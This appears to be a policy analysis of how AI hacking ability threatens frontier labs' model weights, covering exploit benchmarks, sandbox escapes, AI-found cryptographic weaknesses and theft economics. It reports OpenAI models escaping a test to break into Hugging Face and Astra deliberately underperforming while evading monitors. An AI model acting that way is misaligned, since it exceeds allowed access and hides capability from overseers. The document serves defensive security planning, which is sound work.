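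In Moonshot's test, a model gets the source code of software with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint, and must write a working exploit. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3, released in July, solved 33.3% of the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% in October, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

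The test is probably easier than the one UK AISI and CAISI used in July, in which Kimi K3 never gained full control, so an 81% score doesn't mean Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit four in five flaws in well-protected software. AISI's ranges are better evidence of what the model could do in an attack.

Moonshot reached 81% even though it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, so removing it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, attributes the small effect to general training on code, which produced much of the skill even though Moonshot had not set out to train a hacking model. A state might also recover some of the lost ability by training the public version further on hacking material.

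The comparison suggests that if the Chinese government obtained the unrestricted version, it would have a somewhat better hacking model than the public does, perhaps a few weeks earlier. That gain is small compared with a lag of several months behind closed models. Moonshot itself says that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

The Hong Kong servers are a rough check on these estimates because they show a model in use, not just on sale. On AISI's short exercises, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Attackers were using this uncontrolled equivalent by June 2026, within about seven months of Opus 4.5's release and about two months of V4-Pro's. V4-Pro did worse than Opus 4.5 on AISI's cyber ranges, so the lag was longer for long attacks.

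| Route | Delay after an American model goes on sale | What limits a state |
|---|---|---|
| National models | About 4–7 months for China, perhaps a few weeks less | Needs strong AI companies at home |
| Open-weight models | About 4–7 months | Chips to run the model |
| Paid accounts | Almost none | Safeguards, monitoring and bans |
| Stolen credentials | Almost none, and occasionally access before release | Owners and companies may cancel the keys |

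These delays start at a model's release, but the access lag starts when the lab first has the model. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January 2027 that is good enough to breach the lab's own defences, and releases it two months later. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, any state could have an equivalent between July and October 2027, an access lag of six to nine months. The two months are an assumption, and a later release would lengthen the lag.

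A lag of six to nine months helps with changing configurations or fixing software, but it is only a quarter to three-eighths of the two years needed to build the secure inference site in the earlier example. The lag could also change. Chinese companies might stop publishing their best models, which would slow other states but not necessarily China. They might also fall further behind if American companies blocked distillation. The newest closed models are well ahead again, since GPT-6 Astra has solved the hardest of AISI's ranges, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

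### What goes unrecorded

AI companies see only the misuse of their own products. When a group switches from Claude to a private copy of Kimi, Anthropic can no longer see what it does, so a fall in recorded misuse could mean that attackers have found something better. Anthropic found no hacking with its Mythos models, which is encouraging, but this covers only hacking that Anthropic could recognise.

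Investigators are also more likely to find careless attackers. Hunt.io learned about one campaign from the attackers' servers, and Anthropic had the operators' conversations with its model. A state that ran an open-weight model on its own computers and erased its traces might leave no evidence that it had used AI. The recorded attacks therefore probably underrepresent the most capable intelligence services.

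Other biases run the opposite way. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they are not typical. An attack described as "AI-driven" might also have succeeded without AI, since Chinese and Russian hackers were breaking into government networks long before these tools existed. The records are much stronger evidence that AI lets attackers handle more targets with fewer people than that it lets them break into systems they could not breach before.

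By early December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. This lack of confirmation is weak evidence that no state has done so, because the SilkParasite campaign ran for nearly a year and a thief in Dean's test needs less than two months.

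## Signs that AI can breach hardened targets

A state that stole a model's weights would probably keep the theft secret, so a lab can't wait for a confirmed theft before changing its plans. It needs earlier signs that AI can break into a hardened target, meaning a system with active defenders, current patches and strict access limits. The table lists six milestones, roughly from easiest to hardest, and how far AI had got by early December 2026.

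| Milestone | Reached? | Who would see it first | Would it become public? | Meaning for a lab at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over an undefended test network | Yes, in April 2026 | AI companies and government testers | Yes, usually within weeks | Badly maintained systems connected to the lab are at risk |
| Finds zero-days in well-reviewed software | Yes, by April 2026 | The AI company and its partners | Yes, with details after a fix | Prompt patching is no longer enough |
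| Breaks layers meant to contain an intruder | Partly: a browser and an operating system | The AI company | Partly, without product names | Any single layer of software isolation may fail |
| Beats active defenders on an unfamiliar network | Not clearly | Government testers and security firms | Probably | Monitoring can't be the main defence |
| Breaches a real, defended organisation in an authorised exercise | Partly, and once by accident | The organisation and its testers | Rarely | AI can probably get into the office network |
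| Does this repeatedly against classified-grade or SL4-grade systems | Not shown; one disputed claim | Intelligence agencies | Probably only through a leak | SL3 offers little protection against a state with such an AI |

AI has reached some of these milestones out of order. It got into a real company by accident before any test clearly showed that it could beat active defenders.

### From software flaws to broken sandboxes

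When Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in April, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. For a lab at SL3, that level of skill mainly endangers the neglected systems around it, such as a small supplier's network connected to the lab's own.

Finding zero-days in well-reviewed software is a better sign of offensive skill, because many experts have already searched that code and missed them. In its first update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that 1,587 of roughly 1,750 assessed findings in open-source code were real, and rated 1,094 of them high or critical in severity. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge the certificates computers use to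 prove their identity.

The number of candidate flaws AI finds is a poor measure of the threat to a lab, and even one working attack on a hardened product is stronger evidence. To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to reach the flawed program and get past other protections, and the program may still give access to nothing valuable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests in which Astra attacked hardened software. In the first, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 AI subagents. OpenAI's experts supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several new flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another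 12 hours. In the second test, Astra needed no more than 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the browser attack began when the browser opened a web file. A lab employee could therefore give an attacker control of their laptop by opening a malicious page. The attacker would still have to get from the laptop to the weights, perhaps through firmware or a hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines on the same server. OpenAI described no comparable attack on either.

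One of OpenAI's internal tests resembles a lab's own defences more closely. It contains 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to run code, read files and filter outgoing traffic. Astra beat 10 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat one. Astra got past one of the three traffic filters. Labs rely on filters like these to stop a thief from sending the weights out, though OpenAI points out that further layers of security surround this software.

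AI is also getting better at working out what compiled programs do without their source code, which weakens the protection a lab gets from keeping its source code private. In one test of this skill, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when allowed four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs came from private developers, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. An attacker would still need a copy of the compiled program.

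In Irregular's tests, Astra breached no fully hardened target. Its success rate on challenges rated "Hard" was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges. A model with a 35% chance of solving each Elite challenge would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7), so the result rules out a high success rate but not a modest one.

### Active defenders and real organisations

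It is unclear whether AI can beat a competent security team. In April AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Astra has since solved AISI's hardest range, but beating stronger defences built into a network is different from beating staff who can notice an intruder and cut off its access. Astra was also hardly better than its predecessor at Irregular's evasion exercises.

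An AI could sometimes steal data before anyone reacts. This works for a password file but much less well for model weights, because sending several terabytes through a restricted connection may take weeks. The AI would have to stay hidden the whole time, so its ability to evade detection matters more to AI labs than to most organisations.

Authorised tests on real organisations rarely become public. In one that did, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own cloud platform. They found and fixed several real problems. But people directed the search, and they worked on a staging copy, which engineers use to try out changes, so the trial is stronger evidence that AI helps people inspect a system than that it can break in alone. People also directed Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which used Claude.

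The strongest evidence comes from the accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, along with an unnamed, unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. No attacker was directing them. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and because it hosts other people's models and data, it has more ways in than a lab's weight storage should have. But a lab at SL3 should now assume that AI can get into its office network, and concentrate on the barriers between that network and the weights.

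### Senator Warner's statement

The claim that AI has already beaten classified-grade defences rests mainly on one sentence from Senator Mark Warner. He said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

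On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that the model had identified some flaws within hours, though this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

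Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, also warned against taking the sentence literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions" and regretted not saying so in his article, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

That month, more than 100 security experts and company leaders told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were objecting to the restrictions on Anthropic's models, not assessing the NSA's test. If they are right, other companies' models might have done about as well on the same systems, and the threat would extend beyond Anthropic's models.

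The public accounts leave out which systems the agencies tested, what access Mythos had at the start and whether defenders were trying to stop it. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers probably gave Mythos initial access that an outside attacker would lack. Systems that rely on isolation may also go longer without patches.

Most likely, Mythos quickly found serious flaws in many classified systems, and people helped to show what an attacker could do with them. This would still be bad for labs, because a state that already had a bribed employee or an infected device inside a lab could use such a model to get much further. But this isn't good evidence that AI can repeatedly breach classified-grade systems from outside.

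### How the labs define dangerous hacking ability

OpenAI has the most specific threshold. It rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if, without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, hardened systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

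The condition about exploits is demanding because it requires a model to break layers meant to contain an intruder, and to do so in many systems. The condition about whole attacks is closer to breaching a real organisation, and it should worry a lab more because stealing weights takes a whole operation. OpenAI's public explanation of Astra's rating closely follows the wording about exploits, and the main evidence it describes is the browser and operating-system tests. The rating therefore doesn't show that Astra could break into an AI lab.

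On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, which it announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In response, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checked.

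OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The release came less than four weeks after the first announcement. A lab can isolate networks and encrypt files in that time, but it can't put up a shielded building or get new chips.

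GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had rated it only High, the level below Critical. A lab that waits for a Critical rating may already have a model that can break into real companies.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, for which it recommended only SL2, depends on how much a model helps attackers. The company added lower "tracked" capability levels in April 2026, according to an update to its announcement of the September 2025 framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). These levels could give earlier warning. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes them and a new, stricter standard called Security Level 2+, but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

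Anthropic has no equivalent, because its Responsible Scaling Policy covers four kinds of danger and offensive hacking isn't one of them. A model could reach every milestone in the table without its hacking ability triggering a security requirement. In practice Anthropic decides case by case, as when it kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skill.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that companies find it hard to set cyber thresholds and to test whether a model has crossed them. These thresholds mainly cover harm a model could do to the rest of the world, and none requires a lab to find out whether the model could break into the lab itself.

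### False alarms and missed signals

Within days of Warner's statement, people on social media were misreporting it as a confirmed breach of the NSA. Five months later a classified NSA network went down, with no immediate sign of an attack and a possible link to software upgrades (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*). An outage and an attack can look the same at first (Brest, 2026, *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions*). A lab that reorganised its security after every such report would waste a lot of effort.

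Test scores can also overstate a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws in Chrome, but that score was probably inflated. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another that it remembered from training. OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement was real. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

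Missed signals are the more serious problem, because the public usually learns about a capability after the lab does. Anthropic gave its launch partners access to Mythos Preview weeks before announcing it, according to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*. In April, more than 40 organisations had the model, but CISA, America's civilian cyber-defence agency, did not (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The NSA is better placed because it has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. But the public might never have heard of OpenAI's unnamed model if it had not attacked Hugging Face.

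Labs can also miss signs of what their own models can do. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of its internal Model 2 than in earlier assessments because, as Axios reports, its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without monitors detecting it. Astra did this when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, so there is no sign that it hid its hacking skill, but low scores are now less reassuring.

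A foreign state has even less reason to reveal what its models can do. If it learned that its AI could breach a hardened lab, it would gain most by keeping that secret and using the AI. Public tests of American and open-weight models therefore roughly indicate the latest date by which a state could have a capability, and a state with good models of its own might have it sooner.

### Signs that should change a lab's plans

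A lab that waited for any of these signs would start the slow work too late. In the earlier examples, a lab needed two years to prepare a secure site for a finished model, while any state could have an equivalent model six to nine months after the lab did. A lab that started building only when its own model could breach it would be exposed for about 15 to 18 months. AI's success with zero-days and browser sandboxes is already sufficient reason to order buildings and chips and start vetting staff. The remaining signs are useful mainly for deciding when to take quick and costly measures.

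A lab can run the most useful test itself by placing a decoy file the size of its model in a faithful copy of its network and letting its best unreleased model try to copy the file out while the security team defends. OpenAI is already investing in using its models to continuously test its research environment against simulated attacks. If the AI succeeds even once, the lab should move its strongest model to its few best-protected sites and minimize outgoing traffic from them, even if this slows service for customers. The lab should do the same after a near miss, because a state's hackers could help the AI past the step where it got stuck.

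A clear rise in models' ability to evade detection would be another reason to act. If models went from succeeding at about half of Irregular's exercises to nearly all of them, or beat a live security team in an AISI test, a lab could no longer count on noticing a theft in time to stop it. The lab would need physical limits on how fast data can leave, which work even if no one notices the intruder.

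Labs that rent computers should also watch for an AI that escapes from a hypervisor or plants code in server firmware. Either would threaten the separation between a lab and the other users of the same data centre. If either happens, the lab should move its best weights off shared machines, starting with the providers whose security it knows least about. The lab may not hear of the first such attack until months later, because companies withhold the details until a fix is available.

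## How long states take to exploit known weaknesses in cryptography

Most of the flaws that AI has found so far were mistakes in particular programs, which a supplier can usually fix with an update. A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, affects every product that uses the same method, and the only lasting fix is to replace the method everywhere. In the best-known past cases, turning a published weakness into a working attack took roughly four to twelve years, and many organisations took even longer to stop using the method. In 2026, AI found new weaknesses within days or weeks.

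### What cryptography protects at a lab

A lab encrypts its weights in storage and in transit between sites. It also relies on digital signatures. The owner of a file signs it with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Servers use signatures to reject unapproved firmware and software, and the SL5 Standard requires signatures for all code that runs next to the weights.

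Staff logins work in much the same way, because a physical security key proves who holds it by signing a message from the login server. Attestation does too, with a chip signing a statement of the code it is running. A lab can set its systems to release the key that decrypts the weights only to a machine with a valid attestation.

Stored weights are normally encrypted with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same secret key to lock and unlock the data. Digital signatures use public-key cryptography, and so do computers that need to agree on a secret over an open network. Public-key cryptography relies on problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors (RSA) or retracing steps between points on a curve (elliptic-curve cryptography). P-256 is one of the most common curves. Most physical security keys use it by default,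 and Intel uses it for attestation on its server processors, while AMD and Nvidia chose the larger P-384.

The December 2026 warnings seem to concern public-key methods, so a stolen file of weights encrypted with AES should still be unreadable. But a thief who can forge an attestation can get the key from the lab's own system without breaking AES.

### Four older cases

| Method | First published weakness | Practical attack | Known state use | Retirement |
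|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 2004: collisions | 2008: forged certificate | Flame espionage tool, active by 2010 and discovered in 2012 | Firefox in 2011, Windows in 2014 |
| SHA-1 | 2005: theoretical attack | 2017: first collision | None known | Major browsers in 2017; US federal deadline is the end of 2030 |
| 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman | 2005: US guidance limits its use to 2010 | 2015: researchers estimate that a state could afford one | Suspected, from documents leaked in 2013 | US federal use ended after 2013; Chrome dropped it in 2016 |
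| Dual EC random number generator | 2007: possible back door | 2012: intruders exploit it in Juniper firewalls | Suspected, by the United States and China | US standards body advised against it in 2013 and later removed it |

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so if an attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the malicious one. In 2008 researchers used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. The Flame malware was disguised as a Microsoft update using the same kind of collision.

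Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 forgery, found that Flame used an unpublished variant of the attack. Flame's makers, whom press reports identified as American and Israeli, therefore had cryptographers of their own and may have had a working attack before 2008. Microsoft was still signing some certificates with MD5 in 2012, eight years after researchers found the first collisions.

SHA-1 took longer to break because the first attack, in 2005, was too expensive to run. It needed an estimated 2^69 steps. By 2017, better methods had cut this by a factor of 64, to about 2^63, and computing had become much cheaper.

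Diffie-Hellman is a way for two computers to agree on a secret key. Many servers used the same few 1024-bit prime numbers for it, so an attacker could do one very large calculation for a prime and then break each connection that used it with little extra computation. Researchers estimated in 2015 that the calculation would cost hundreds of millions of dollars per prime, and that breaking the most useful one would let an attacker decrypt connections to about two-thirds of the servers for one common kind of private network. The NSA could afford this, though a criminal could not, and leaked documents about the NSA's decryption of such networks are consistent with the estimate.

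Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA, shows how one state can take over another's weakness. In 2007 two Microsoft engineers pointed out that whoever had chosen one of its constants might be able to predict its output. In 2012 intruders replaced that constant in Juniper's firewalls with their own, which would have let them decrypt traffic passing through. Juniper found the change in 2015, and Bloomberg later reported that investigators blamed a Chinese group.

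These cases are famous because the attacks eventually worked or the stakes were high, so they are a poor guide to the average weakness. The lags are also upper limits, because the public learns about a state's attack only if someone detects or leaks it. For example, IBM and the NSA knew about a general technique for attacking ciphers by 1974, more than fifteen years before academics published it.

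Replacing a method takes so long partly because new software has to keep working with old equipment. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, gives the example of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address book. American agencies had to adopt it by December 2009, but nearly seventeen years later some federal addresses still had no signatures. Hurst also explains that adding a new method isn't enough, because an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root (a key that many computers trust by default) exposes every computer that still trusts that root, even those that also trust the replacement.

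### HAWK, AES and 1024-bit RSA

HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Claude Mythos Preview had worked on the problem for about 60 hours with one researcher, at a usage cost of about $100,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

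Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it, which was about the best outcome defenders could hope for. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already choosing new methods, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography depends on.

The same model also sped up an existing attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. This does not threaten AES in normal use. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that such a speed-up is hard to verify, and even a computer-checked proof may need experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether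 it recovered the keys.

A state looking for a usable attack would have the same advantage. A computer can automatically test whether an attack produces a working key or signature, so an AI could try thousands of ideas without a person reading each one.

In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found within weeks with guidance from human experts. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). US government rules have disallowed new signatures with keys this short since 2014. Some old devices still accept these keys, so a lab should look for them in building controls and server firmware, which it replaces less often than its main software.

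### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day.

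Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the dates of discovery. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the findings did not affect the American post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out", and will move critical systems earlier.

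*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this research, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the labs did.

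The labs' dates are earlier than everyone else's. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google had set itself a target of 2029. Britain still advises organisations with critical systems to finish their most important work by the start of 2031. These two companies have seen the findings, and a company does not usually bring forward a project of this size by years unless it thinks the danger is real.

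### Whether P-256 is the weak method

Most outsiders guess that the weakness affects elliptic curves of about 256 bits. Valsorda (2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*) noticed that the NSA told operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but accepted RSA as a stopgap. He concluded that P-256 and Curve25519, another popular curve, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. The attack presumably runs on ordinary computers, since AI companies made the discovery and nobody had reported a breakthrough in quantum computers.

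Hurst found the list less convincing because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the agency might have written the same list without any new attack. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) also points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving an algorithm out does not mean it is insecure.

Google's next step supports Valsorda. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that Google intends Chrome to stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, from 15 March 2027. Some reports said that Chrome would stop trusting all P-256 certificates, but a website's own P-256 key will keep working if no authority above it uses P-256. Google strongly encourages sites to replace those keys too.

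According to Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, the plan affects about one in four unexpired web certificates, but nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. Google gave certificate authorities 102 days' notice, compared with more than two years when Chrome retired SHA-1. Google also took part in the private talks, so its hurry is better evidence than the NSA's list.

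The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken", according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Schneier also warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. They call a method broken if an attack on it needs fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry out the attack in practice.

Breaking a P-256 key should take about 2^128 steps. Suppose a new attack needs only 2^80, and a state can do a million billion steps a second. Each key would still take 38 years to break. Improving the attack by another factor of 1,024 would cut that to two weeks, so a weakness that is no immediate threat could become a serious one within months.

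P-256 is therefore more likely than not to be weaker than it should be, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the NSA had known about the attack for years, because in 2015 it dropped P-256 from its approved list and told suppliers not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves. This would explain why the agency now seems confident that P-384 is safe for the time being. But the NSA said in 2015 that its concern was quantum computers, and it kept approving P-384, which is also an elliptic curve. Wang's theory is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

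### Whether AI shortens the lag, and for whom

AI clearly shortens the search for a weakness, but it is less clear how much it shortens the next stage, making the attack cheap enough to run. For SHA-1, that stage took twelve years, partly because the attackers had to wait for cheaper computers. AI can find better methods, but an attack that needs a huge amount of computing still requires the chips, which favours the United States and China over smaller states.

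The American labs, which have the best models, benefit first, followed by the agencies and companies they choose to tell. Any head start for defenders lasts only until a foreign state has an equally good model, which in the earlier example took six to nine months from the day a lab had the model. The labs have not published the dates of their undisclosed discoveries, but if a lab's model made one in July 2026, a foreign model might be able to repeat it between January and April 2027. The labs' own migration could run until the end of June 2027, so any systems not moved earlier as critical would be exposed for two to five months.

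A foreign state might be slower than this. It could have a model capable of finding the weakness and still not find it, and the two labs may have been lucky or had unusually good mathematicians to guide the work. But a rival now knows that there is something to find, and can narrow its search by seeing which curve Chrome is dropping. The agencies presumably accepted this risk because most organisations won't replace their cryptography without a public warning.

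AI probably changes least for the NSA and its closest rivals, which have employed expert cryptographers for decades and may already have had secret attacks. It could change much more for a state that has money and computers but few expert cryptographers.

### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

A state can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once it can break the encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. It is a serious problem for diplomatic messages, which can stay sensitive for decades, but model weights become outdated quickly. If a state recorded a transfer of weights in December 2026 and could not decrypt it until 2029, the model would be two or three years old by then. If open-weight models kept trailing the leading models by four to seven months in hacking skill, as they did in 2026, anyone could already have downloaded a better one.

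Recorded traffic could still help a thief in other ways. It may contain passwords, network plans, research ideas or personal details that an intelligence service could use to put pressure on an employee. If the attack became practical within months, the weights would still be valuable too. A lab can protect new traffic fairly easily, because software for post-quantum key exchange is already widely available, but it can't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

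Forged signatures and logins are more urgent because they let an attacker into systems that are running today. An attacker who worked out a firmware supplier's private key could sign malicious firmware, and the lab's servers would accept it. With a chip maker's attestation key, the attacker could make an ordinary computer look like an approved machine and request the key to the weights. Forging logins is a little harder. The attacker would need an employee's public key, which is normally stored on the login server. At a lab like Anthropic, the attacker would also need a company device.

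int08h asks what an attacker would need besides a public key. It might be a large collection of signatures from the same device, or a giant table that somebody has to calculate only once. The answer decides who is at risk. If every key costs millions of dollars to break, a state will go after the few that thousands of machines trust, such as those of firmware suppliers and certificate authorities. A lab should therefore replace those first, but they are often the hardest to change because manufacturers build them into the hardware.

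### What changes in older security plans

RAND's SL4 has four independent layers of protection, and SL5 has eight. Layers that all check signatures with P-256 are not independent, since one discovery could defeat them together. Suppose a lab has four layers and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each. If the layers are independent, the attacker gets through all four once in 10,000 attempts (0.1^4). If three of them rely on the same method and the attacker has broken it, only the fourth layer remains, and the attacker gets through once in ten attempts.

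The same problem affects the SL5 Standard's rule that traffic on long-distance links must pass through encryption devices from two suppliers, because both devices could use the same curve. Anyone relying on that rule should now also require the two devices to use different methods.

Chips are the hardest part of a plan to correct. A chip uses a built-in method to check the first code it runs, and an update may not be able to change that method. A lab that starts in January 2027 can still ask for post-quantum signatures without losing time, because in the critical path set out earlier it finishes its requirements in June and then waits 30 months for chips. A lab that settled its chip design in 2026 may have to either keep the old method or wait again for new chips. Hurst advises buyers to ask suppliers, before committing to a product, to demonstrate how a device would switch to another method.

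Suppliers may be more willing to help than they were before December, because many of them will have to build quantum-resistant products anyway. New equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. The suppliers' help matters because the labs have promised to migrate only their own systems, and Anthropic rents capacity from at least six companies. Chrome's deadline won't force labs to migrate their internal services, because it doesn't cover private certificate authorities, which companies often use for such services.

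The migration also competes with other security work. Anthropic has to finish it by the end of June 2027, one day before the deadline for most of the security improvements on its private list. The same engineers will presumably do much of the work on both, so one of the two may be late.

The new methods could also be weak. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate result that slightly weakens the mathematics behind the two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. There is no practical attack, and Valsorda considers the result completely theoretical. But Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the two standards in the long run. A lab can protect itself by using hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had long resisted hybrids, but its December guidance allows them for key exchange.

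## Why better hacking models are also more worth stealing

A lab's security and its attackers' skill are linked because the attackers want the lab's models. When a lab trains a model that is much better at hacking, foreign states have a stronger reason to steal it. The model also shows that such skill is possible and that states may soon have it too. After a jump in AI's hacking skill, states therefore become both more motivated and more able to steal models, though not at the same speed.

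### When a theft is worth attempting

A state has reason to attempt a theft if the chance of success times the value of the model exceeds the expected cost:

p × V > C + q × L

Here p is the chance of success, and V is the stolen model's value beyond what the state could get by easier means. C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance that someone traces it to the state, and L is what the state would then lose, for example through sanctions.

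Stealing a lab's model becomes more valuable to a state as soon as the lab has a better hacking model and the state knows about it. The theft becomes more likely to succeed and costs less to attempt later, when the state gets similar tools. It is unclear whether the state becomes more or less likely to be caught, because the lab's monitoring may improve as fast as the attackers' ability to hide. How much the state would lose if caught depends mostly on politics.

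The numbers in the table are invented. The operation costs $10 million, the most that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, and has a 50% chance of exposure, which would cost the state $100 million. The expected cost is therefore $60 million.

| Situation | Extra value (V) | Chance of success (p) | Expected gain | Expected cost | Worth attempting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | $400m | 10% | $40m | $60m | No |
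| New model worth twice as much | $800m | 10% | $80m | $60m | Yes |
| New model, but the lab has halved the chance of success | $800m | 5% | $40m | $60m | No |
| New model, but distillation gives the state half its value | $400m | 10% | $40m | $60m | No |
| As in the row above, but better tools double the chance of success and halve the operation's cost | $400m | 20% | $80m | $55m | Yes |

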